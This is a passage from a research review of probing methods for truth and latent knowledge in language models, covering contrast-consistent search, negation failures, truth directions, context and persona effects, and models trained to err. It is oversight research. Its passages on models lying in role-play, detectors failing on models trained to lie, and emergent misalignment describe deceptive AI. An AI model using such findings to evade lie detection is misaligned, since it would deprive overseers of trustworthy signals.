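The wording of a prompt affected the probes' results even without an inserted distractor. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probes on Chinchilla did better when the prompt asked for literal and careful answers, whether or not it presented a "Professor Smith" as the one answering. The differences were less systematic for the T5 models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a detector of knowledge should not depend on such details of wording.

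### Why an irrelevant word can satisfy the loss

The Banana result is puzzling at first, because the random word is the same in both texts of a pair. A probe that detected only the word would give p⁺ = p⁻, which is consistent only if both are 0.5. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) offers an explanation. Let r be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let e now be +1 for the label "positive" and −1 for "negative". Suppose the network represents the product e × r in its own direction, as earlier work suggests networks often do. This product changes sign within every pair, as truth does. It averages zero across all the texts labelled "positive", so normalisation doesn't remove it. If it varies more than e × a, the probe will probably find it first.

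Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, had already argued that the CCS loss contributes little. PCA and a related method reached 97% and 98% of its accuracy in the original experiments. Since guessing gives 50%, it is fairer to compare scores above that level, and on his figures the shares are then 91% and 93%. Either way, most of the performance comes from the contrast pairs. Emmons also showed why such different methods give similar results. Let X and Y be the projections of h⁺ and h⁻ onto some direction. Normalisation makes both averages zero, so

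Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA maximises this sum, so its objective is nearly the same as that of CCS.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than expected from their accuracies alone. They took this as a hint that future methods with different motivations might also behave alike. Emmons's formula weakens that inference, because the two methods differ less than their motivations suggest.

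Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each part of the CCS loss in turn on Llama-2-7b. On five datasets where full CCS scored 87% to 100%, the confidence loss alone scored 81% to 100%, while the consistency loss, which encodes the logic of negation, scored only 60% to 70% alone. The confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in these datasets truth was usually among them. PCA also finds such directions, but it is not always an adequate substitute for CCS. On activations read at the full stop after the answer, PCA scored 51% to 56% on three datasets where CCS scored 92% to 98%.

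They also found a naturally occurring distractor in COPA, a test of common-sense reasoning in which the model chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects. CCS averaged 59% accuracy on it. The direction with the strongest contrast separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, such as a dinner host's guests being gracious or going hungry. The next direction predicted the correct choice with 70% accuracy. So the network represented something close to truth, but sentiment was more prominent. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) describes the same dependence on salience in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Its unsupervised probes rely on the desired feature being the most salient difference within the pairs, while supervised probes only require the feature to be present.

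### Clustering before normalising

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove such distractors before training. Their method, Cluster-Norm, averages the two activations in each pair. The average cancels whatever changes sign within the pair, including e × a, but keeps what the two texts share, such as the word "Banana". The method then clusters the pairs by these averages and normalises each group separately. In a group where every text ends in "Banana", e × r equals e, so subtracting the average of the "positive" texts removes it. Truth still varies within the group, so the subtraction does not remove it. The table gives mean accuracies for Mistral-7B, with 30% of the data held back for testing.

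| Dataset and prompt | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-Norm | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| IMDb, random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| IMDb, Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| IMDb, Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | CCS | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | PCA | 66% | 66% | 81% |
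| CommonClaim, "Professor" prompt | CCS | 76% | 76% | 81% |
| CommonClaim, "Professor" prompt | PCA | 79% | 79% | 81% |

Cluster-Norm recovers much of the performance lost to the random words, though it remains well short of the supervised probe. In the experiment with Alice's opinion, it helps CCS but barely changes PCA. Most of the other five models also improved, but Phi-2 got worse in the opinion experiment. The method assumes that the pair averages contain nothing related to the answer, which Laurito and colleagues say needs more study. This assumption could fail for film reviews, because both texts in a pair contain the same review and their average may well encode its sentiment. If the algorithm grouped the pairs by sentiment, normalisation would remove the property the probe is supposed to find.

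Cluster-Norm made no difference on CommonClaim, a collection of true and false statements that includes common misconceptions. Logistic regression scored 81% with every prompt, so the labels were equally easy to decode. The instructions to be literal and careful seem to have changed how prominent truth was, and there was no separate distractor for the clustering to remove.

### The model's knowledge or a character's

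Better normalisation also does not solve the main conceptual problem. Representing what various people believe can help a language model predict human writing, and each person's beliefs are roughly consistent too. If Alice thinks a claim is true, she thinks its negation is false. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more logical rules to the loss would not help, because a coherent character's beliefs would also satisfy them. Laurito and colleagues accept that Cluster-Norm cannot separate what a model knows from what it simulates someone else knowing.

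It is less certain how often this happens in practice, and the best evidence for optimism is a failed replication. Laurito and colleagues repeated the anti-capitalist experiment on Mistral-7B. The examples of Alice's behaviour cut the model's own accuracy on company texts from 96% to 39%. Yet most CCS probes remained accurate with ordinary normalisation, and none learned to predict her answers; PCA scored 100%. Probes trained without labels thus recovered the right answer even though the model's output was usually wrong, as Burns and colleagues had hoped they could. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B, which is a tenth the size of Chinchilla, does not represent Alice's view prominently enough to mislead a probe. If so, the problem could get worse as models improve. The task is also easy, since the topic is apparent from the text and no knowledge of disputed facts is needed.

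*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still interprets CCS in the original way, treating the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of whether a proposition is true. One defence of this reading, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that a network contains only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the list would be long, because the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people all help predict internet text. Even with a short list, researchers would have to decide which entry was the model's own view, and checking the candidates against known answers would require the human labels that CCS was meant to avoid.

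## Do supervised truth probes track truth or something correlated with it?

For simple facts, human labels are reliable enough to train on, and a supervised probe at least has a definite target. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 short statements on six topics. For five topics, they took tables of facts and made false statements by copying a value from another row, so that "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The sixth topic consisted of scientific facts and their opposites, which ChatGPT generated and two people checked. They trained the probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five topics and tested it on the remaining one, so it could not succeed by memorising which city belongs to which country.

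At the best of five layers, Azaria and Mitchell's probe averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama-2-7b. The same classifier reached only 54% on BERT's representations of the sentences. This suggests that wording provides few cues to truth that carry over between topics, although a classifier that counts short word sequences would test this more directly. In a list of examples, the probe's scores also differed from the probabilities that the model gave the sentences. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", while the probe scored them 0.03 and 0.62. Azaria and Mitchell concluded that language models internally represent whether a statement is accurate. Their probe was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, reaching 64% at the best layer, or 71% with an adjusted threshold.

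### Negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA-30B and then negated the test statements. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which changed the correct label from true to false.

| Test statements | Training data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
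| Scientific facts | Affirmative, other topics | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, other topics | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts | All affirmative, plus negated company statements | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | Affirmative, other topics | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated company statements | Affirmative, other topics | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated company statements | All affirmative, plus negated facts | 60% | 63% | 57% |

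Probes trained only on affirmative statements did worse than guessing on negated statements in five of six cases. About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score 50%. Adding negated statements on another topic to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 63%, even though that data also contained the affirmative version of every test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann inferred that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

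CCS, the unsupervised method, did no better on pairs made of a plain statement and its negation, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. At the last layer it gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect the negation. Normalisation should have prevented this, but subtracting each group's average only stops a linear probe from detecting the difference between groups, and this probe had a hidden layer.

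Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that more varied data would not fully solve the problem. Researchers can only train on statements whose labels are beyond dispute, and among these, truth nearly coincides with many other properties, such as being true and free of negation, being true and written in the style of Wikipedia, being commonly believed, or being accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties would score well, and might even score higher than a probe for truth where the labels are wrong. For example, one statement labelled true was that humans have five senses, which many people believe but is not clearly correct.

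Some of these alternatives are much easier to rule out than others. Researchers can easily create negated statements by adding "not" to a sentence. To distinguish truth from common belief, they need true claims that few people believe but that are still certain enough to label, and these are harder to find.

### Two directions instead of one

Accuracy well below 50% on negated statements means that the probe relies on a feature whose correlation with truth is reversed for those statements. This can happen even if the activations also encode truth. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is a × t and another is b × t × p, where a and b are positive.

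| Statement | t | p | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +a | +b |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | −a | −b |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | +a | −b |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −a | +b |

The second coordinate is positive whenever Paris appears with France, whether the sentence asserts the connection or denies it.

A difference-of-means probe trained on the two affirmative statements has weights (2a, 2b). It gives the true negated statement a score of 2a² − 2b², and the false one the negative of that. If a is larger than b, the probe still classifies both correctly. If a and b are equal, both statements score zero and the probe cannot tell them apart. If b is larger, it labels the true one false and the false one true. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the second coordinate and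 leaves weights of (2a, 0).

A few negations are not enough for this. If negations make up a share q of the training data, the second weight is 2b(1 − 2q). Levinstein and Herrmann's 550 negated company statements were about 3% of their training data, which would shrink this weight by only 7%. Their probe was a neural network and could have learned a more complicated rule, but so few examples provided little training signal for one.

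Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found this structure in Llama-3-8B. They approximated each activation as

h ≈ μ + t g + t p s,

where μ is the average activation for the dataset, g is a general truth direction and s is a direction whose sign depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated. They estimated g and s by least squares from statements on several topics and tested them on a topic they had left out. Projection onto g separated true from false statements with an AUROC close to 1 for both polarities. Projection onto s gave an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The direction g also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, none of which were in its training data. Similar pairs of directions appeared in models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 families.

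A probe can also use information outside the two directions. When Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. But a direction trained on what remained of the activations for affirmative and negated city statements did not transfer to other topics. Each topic therefore seems to have its own features that correlate with truth.

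Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from g and a correction for polarity. On unseen topics it reached 94% accuracy, about the same as ordinary logistic regression at 95%. They also tested both on 104 replies that Llama wrote in role-play scenarios, some of which gave it a reason to lie. The new classifier stayed at 94%, while logistic regression fell to 79%. These results on prompted lies may not carry over to models trained to lie. Cooney (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that on such models, the median balanced accuracy of detectors based on activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65.

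### Transfer and probable text

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had already shown that negated training data helps, and they tested more of the features that a probe might track instead of truth. They used Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their main datasets were built from fixed templates about city locations, Spanish word meanings and number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They added negations of the first two, "smaller than" versions of the third, and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". For false city statements, they drew wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was not especially likely to be true. They also tested on more varied statements from earlier work, including Azaria and Mitchell's company dataset.

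In Marks and Tegmark's patching experiments, swapping activations at the end of a statement, including its full stop, changed whether the model then labelled the statement true or false. They therefore trained their probes on the activation at the full stop.

In the two larger models, logistic regression, difference-of-means and CCS probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements all classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary share no topic and hardly any wording, so a feature specific to one template cannot explain the result. Training on negated city statements as well as affirmative ones mostly improved accuracy on negated Spanish translations. Transfer was generally better in the larger models.

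Marks and Tegmark also compared the directions for affirmative and negated statements. In the notation of the small model, these directions are (a, b) and (a, −b), and their cosine similarity is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²). This is close to −1 when b dominates, 0 when the two are equal, and close to 1 when a dominates. In Llama-2-13B, the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first computes something like "close association", which links Paris with France, and later something more abstract that fits both kinds of statement. A probe on an early layer could then fail on negations even though one on a later layer succeeds.

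A truth probe might also be tracking how probable the text is. Llama-2-70B's log-probability for a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the Spanish translations. For the negated versions the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark built a control dataset of 10,000 nonfactual texts that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained to tell these apart did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge. A truth probe that succeeds on both affirmative and negated statements must be using something other than probability.

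For the larger models, these experiments make it unlikely that the best probes rely only on topic, template, the presence of "not", close association or text probability. They don't establish whether the probes detect truth or a closely related property, such as being commonly believed or verifiable. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limitation, which arises because they deliberately chose simple, uncontroversial statements.

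### Turning false statements into true ones

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. Their prompt gave two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third translation for the model to label. They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements and measured

effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements),

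where D is the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model called false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. None of the directions came from probes trained on Spanish words.

| Probe's training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
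| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Larger than | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Difference of means had the larger effect in every row, although the probe types classify the Spanish statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark explain this with a feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction overlaps with truth's. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from the truth direction to avoid interference from this feature, which helps it classify. In a difference of means, the feature cancels out. Difference of means did worse in the earlier example of truth and familiar wording because the confounder there was correlated with truth and so did not cancel.

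Part of the advantage of difference of means may come from making a larger change. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raised the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For difference of means, the step's length is the distance between the two averages. For any other direction, the step is shorter: that distance multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the direction and the line joining the averages.

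The bottom row weakens the case that the intervention isolates truth. In the 13B model, the direction from likely and unlikely text had a far larger effect than the one from number comparisons in both forms. Truth and probability are almost interchangeable in affirmative Spanish translations, so a change in either could produce the same answer. The reverse intervention, which turned true statements into false ones, distinguished them better in the 70B model, where the difference-of-means directions from true and false statements had effects of 0.89 to 1.03 and the one from likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.27. The same intervention on negated translations would have been a better test, because truth and probability diverge there.

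### Training on many datasets

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether one linear boundary can separate correct from incorrect answers across very different tasks. A probe first trained only on TruthfulQA, using Llama-2-7b-chat, scored 82% on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, nine points worse than asking the model whether the answer was correct. Fine-tuning the whole model on TruthfulQA gave similar results, with 80% on new questions and 57% elsewhere, so the linear probe's limited capacity cannot be the main reason it failed. The training data did not distinguish correctness from whatever else separates TruthfulQA's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

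Liu and colleagues then trained on more than 40 datasets and tested on types of task left out of training, including summarisation and sentence completion. Accuracy rose to about 70%. The variety of datasets mattered more than their size, and an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for high performance.

They take this as support for a shared representation of truthfulness. The result is encouraging, but part of the gain could come from GPT-4's writing style. For many text-generation datasets, GPT-4 wrote the false answers, while the correct ones came from the original dataset. If GPT-4's style is recognisable, a probe could learn it on some tasks and apply it to others. An accuracy of 70% is also low enough that the probe could be relying on features that work on only some of the tasks.

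The answer format also affects what a probe's score can show. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and *LUMOS* (2026) both build on Azaria and Mitchell's probe, and *LUMOS* adapts it to multiple-choice questions. It attaches each of four options to the question, scores all four and picks the highest, so it doesn't need a threshold. But a probe that measured how closely each option is associated with the question could often choose correctly without tracking truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* changes the labels instead, sorting statements into true, false and neither. A two-class probe has to classify every statement as true or false, even those that are neither.

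The evidence so far favors the view that activations contain a truth signal, which probes trained on narrow data fail to isolate. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed systematically, and training on a balanced mix of affirmative and negated statements largely fixes the failure in the models that Bürger and colleagues studied. A probe trained on number comparisons also works on Spanish vocabulary, which topic-specific cues alone would not explain. This conclusion applies to short factual statements. In longer answers and mixed tasks, the signal is either weaker or harder to separate from features correlated with it.

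### Where a truth signal could come from

It is not obvious why a network trained only to predict text would encode whether a statement is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it learns to do so because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text says that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, a model can predict what follows better by assigning more probability to another falsehood.

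A collection of 2,913 news articles provides only thin evidence that false claims tend to appear together. Two events from the same article were both marked "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. However, annotations of this kind usually record whether the text presents an event as having happened. A correct report that nobody was injured would then count as a "false" event, so the clustering may be of little use as evidence about false claims.

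The experiments with small transformers are more informative. Each training sequence had four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. Knowing which case applies makes the second attribute easier to predict. When there are very many possible attributes, it saves

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

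bits per sequence, which is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 but only about 0.08 at ρ = 0.99. Even at 0.99, a one-layer transformer learned to use this information. It memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 training batches. Only after about 7,500 did a linear probe suddenly become able to separate true sequences from false ones, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident after a false pair.

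Ravfogel and colleagues traced how this worked. The transformer's attention layer averages the vectors for the subject and the attribute. Training had made each subject's vector roughly opposite to that of its correct attribute, so the two nearly cancelled in a true pair and left a longer vector in a false one. The next step rescales vectors to a common length, which converts the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect. Before the rescaling, linear probes did no better than guessing. Small transformers trained on pairs of English factual statements also memorised first and developed a linear encoding later. Ravfogel and colleagues present the mechanism as one possible way for such an encoding to arise and do not claim that large models use it.

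In Llama-3-8B, the probability of a correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and average false activations tended to raise that probability again, so this direction affects the model's predictions as well as a probe's score.

The small model has no negated statements, and it computes whether an attribute matches the one it has memorised for that subject. In the earlier notation this is t × p, so a model would need a further step to compute the truth of a sentence containing "not". "True" here also means only that the attribute is the one that usually follows the subject in the training data. A network that learned truth in this way would mark a popular misconception as true if most of its training text repeated it, and the simple statements in Marks and Tegmark's datasets could not distinguish truth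 from what most texts say. That would require statements that most texts get wrong but that the model can work out from other things it has learned.

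## Whose beliefs does a truth probe follow when the context asserts something false?

The statements in Marks and Tegmark's datasets had no speaker and no earlier text. Most text that a language model learns to predict has a speaker, who may be wrong. Suppose a medieval physician in a story explains that bad air causes plague. The claim is false, but the story presents it as fact and the physician believes it. Training a probe on isolated statements cannot determine whether it tracks what is true, what the text presents as fact, or what the speaker believes, because the true statements are also the ones an informed speaker would believe, and no earlier text contradicts them.

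In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn about truth by learning about speakers. Reliable sources tend to share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can group these sources into a "truthful persona" and predict that if a source is right about vaccines, it will be right about other things. If they are right, a truth probe might detect text that resembles what reliable speakers write.

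Joshi and colleagues first probed Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, while it read questions from TruthfulQA. A linear probe predicted from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 65%. Since Alpaca had not yet answered, the probe cannot have relied on the answer. They suggest that it detected the question's style or a false assumption in the question.

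Their arithmetic experiment separates truth from the speaker more directly. They trained a small transformer on equations labelled with the name of an agent. Each operator had a "true" meaning, such as addition, and a "false" one, such as subtraction. Some agents mostly used the true meanings, and others mostly used the false ones. The researchers then probed the activation at the equals sign in equations that paired agents with an operator the transformer had never seen them use. For the least truthful agent, one probe recovered the true answer 93% of the time and another recovered the false answer 96% of the time. For the most truthful agent, the figures were 100% and 79%. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. The transformer therefore seems to compute both answers and then select one depending on the agent. But the researchers chose the true meanings at random,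 so "true" meant only what the reliable agents agreed on.

### Premises in the prompt

A truth probe's score can also depend on earlier sentences that have no named speaker. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed premises before a hypothesis and measured the effect on the hypothesis's score. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, and the hypothesis is that "June" is the correct answer. Write p(h) for the probe's score without premises and p(h; q⁺) for its score after premises that the prompt calls correct. The premise effect is

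PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h).

The most informative case is a true premise that the prompt calls incorrect. The denial should weaken the premise's effect on a hypothesis's score only if the score depends on what the prompt asserts, rather than on what the model knows about the premise. With Llama-2-7b, Schouten and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on science questions. Hypotheses that followed from the premises had an average score of 0.78 when the prompt affirmed the premises and 0.59 when it denied them. For hypotheses that the premises contradicted, the averages were 0.24 and 0.41. The probe depended heavily on what the prompt asserted, although its training data had contained no premises. In OLMo-7B, instruction tuning strengthened this tendency in the later layers.

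The probe did not follow the context consistently, however. Schouten and colleagues also replaced the premises with random characters, q̃, and compared the resulting change with the normal premise effect:

error = |p(h; q̃) − p(h)| / |PE|.

This ratio averaged 1.04 for the same probe, so meaningless text typically moved the score about as far as relevant premises did. With unrelated premises, it was 0.90. The ratios fell to 0.52 and 0.58 when the best probe of this type was trained with premises, which is still a large error.

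Another dataset consisted of descriptions of pictures that Llama could not see. Statements that followed from a description averaged 0.90 on a probe trained with premises when the prompt called the description correct, and still averaged 0.81 when the prompt called it incorrect. Llama could not check the descriptions, so knowledge that they were accurate cannot explain the high score. The probe may have responded mostly to whether the statement fit the description, much as an early-layer truth probe can respond to the association between Paris and France while ignoring the word "not".

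Schouten and colleagues then moved Llama-2-13b's activations at the end of affirmed premises towards "false" along a probe's direction. The probe's scores for hypotheses that followed from the premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and those for contradicted hypotheses rose. The model therefore uses something along this direction when it processes later sentences. But they measured the effect along the same direction, so the experiment does not show that the model's answers would change.

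### Conversations that invert a probe

In a longer conversation, a truth probe's scores can reverse altogether. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions, attached both answers to each, and trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at "Yes" or "No" to separate factual answers from nonfactual ones. For a question qᵢ with factual answer aᵢ⁺ and nonfactual answer aᵢ⁻, let φ be the probe's score before its conversion to a probability. Their summary measure is

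margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)].

If the factual answer scores 2 and the other scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin, and if the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3. A context that lowers both scores equally does not change the margin, so a negative margin means nonfactual answers outscore factual ones on balance.

In the first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and the prompt then gave two examples of reversed answers. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%, and the probe's margin turned negative. An obvious explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. To address this, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labelling the factual answer as factual in both, so the probe had to find a direction that stayed the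 same under either kind of prompt.

They then tested the new probe on two conversations that Gemma had not taken part in, replaying them as if it had written the replies. One was part of a published exchange in which a model discusses its own consciousness. The other was a script, written by a language model, in which a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

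| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% correct | 95% | 95% |
| Gemma's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

A poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain the result. The reversal appeared about as soon as factuality became decodable, roughly a third of the way through the network, and persisted in later layers. It also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, which may be worse at using context.

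The chakras result is better evidence about truth than the consciousness result, because whether a language model has subjective experience is disputed and the researchers labeled "no" as correct. After a long role-play, the "you" in "Do you experience qualia?" could also refer to the character, for whom "yes" may be the right answer. General facts have no such ambiguity, which may be part of why their margin held.

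Lampinen and colleagues also interpret the reversals as role-play, and two more experiments support this interpretation. In the first, a script had two language models argue about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth with the side Gemma was voicing. In the second, the researchers followed the chakras conversation with one exchange in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions then recovered substantially but stayed below zero.

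Stories clearly presented as fiction had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and one about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it somewhat more. False content alone therefore does not reverse the probe. However, the stories differed from the conversations in form and topic as well as framing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of taking on a role.

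Interventions can become unreliable in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues found another direction, at the token before the answer, that predicted whether the correct answer was "yes". Steering along it made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. The effect on questions about consciousness stayed much the same. Because this direction came from a different token position, the experiment does not test whether Gemma uses the direction described earlier, which reversed.

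A probe's scores can shift without any role-play. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then applied the same probe after the user replied. When the user just asked again and the model kept a wrong answer, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by an average of 0.32 on questions absent from its training data. In an analysis that included its training questions, the estimate also rose when the model switched to a correct answer supplied by the user, and fell when the user persuaded it to abandon one. The rise for wrong answers the model kept occurred even when it repeated them exactly. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, not the truth. Llama-3-8B gave similar results, but the pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models, and Tran did not intervene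 on the activations.

### Personas from prompts and from training

Changes in a probe's score would be easier to interpret if they came with other signs of belief. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, combined truth probes with tests of whether a model defends a claim and reasons from it. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B the personas of ten historical figures, including Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they compared claims the persona would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, with claims the persona would have rejected. All of these claims are false today, so a difference in results between the two groups cannot come from truth itself.

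Some personas came from a prompt or from examples in the context. Others came from training, either on 300 answers written in character or through Open Character Training, a longer procedure that also uses a written description of the character's worldview. For comparison, the researchers included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly well beyond that data's subject. These models were trained on bad medical advice.

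When given only a persona prompt, Llama presented itself as the assigned character in every identity test, but its truth representation changed little. Falsehoods the character would have believed gained 0.86 on the probe's raw scale relative to those it would have rejected, and the difference was positive for all 15 personas. This shift was small and did not place those claims among the true ones.

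The next table gives the results for the trained versions of Llama. Probe scores are scaled so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. To test whether a model would defend a claim, the researchers presented the claim as the model's own statement and replied that many experts disagree.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
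| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The first two concern a persona's outdated beliefs. The probe score for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse their perpetrators, while its other two figures cover a broader set of falsehoods. The paper also reports the 0.12 elsewhere as a result from an earlier layer, measured against the claims the persona would reject. Even so, the first row differs greatly from the others. A model can speak fluently as Darwin and still withdraw Darwin's mistakes when challenged, often without leaving the role, but character training makes it much more committed to them.

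Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. This is a serious concern because the outdated beliefs apparently scored nearly 0.4, well above ordinary falsehoods, even before training on answers in character. That training raised their score by only 0.05, to 0.43. Many people once wrote these claims down as fact, so the probe may be responding to how plausible or familiar they are. The researchers point out that the direction separating what a persona would believe from what it would reject is almost at right angles to the truth direction. This suggests that the probe does not simply detect the persona's opinion, but it does not rule out coherence or likelihood. A better test would use texts that are likely in character but make no factual claims, similar to Marks and Tegmark's control texts.

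These small shifts are hard to reconcile with the reversals in Gemma. The position of the statements probably doesn't explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn and Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's answers, but moving the statements to the model's turn made no significant difference. The content of the context may matter more, since the chakras conversation discusses at length the same claims that the questions test, while a prompt like "you are Darwin" contains no extended argument for the aether. Testing Gemma's question pairs under persona prompts, and the historical claims after long conversations about them, would help settle this.

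### A speaker trained to make mistakes

The strongest evidence that probes can still decode the truth when a model answers incorrectly comes from models trained to make particular mistakes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained 96 such models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve tasks. This Alice is reliable, unlike the one whose opinion misled the unsupervised probes. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

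They trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, and tested them on prompts with Bob, where the two often differ. To summarise the results, they calculated the

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

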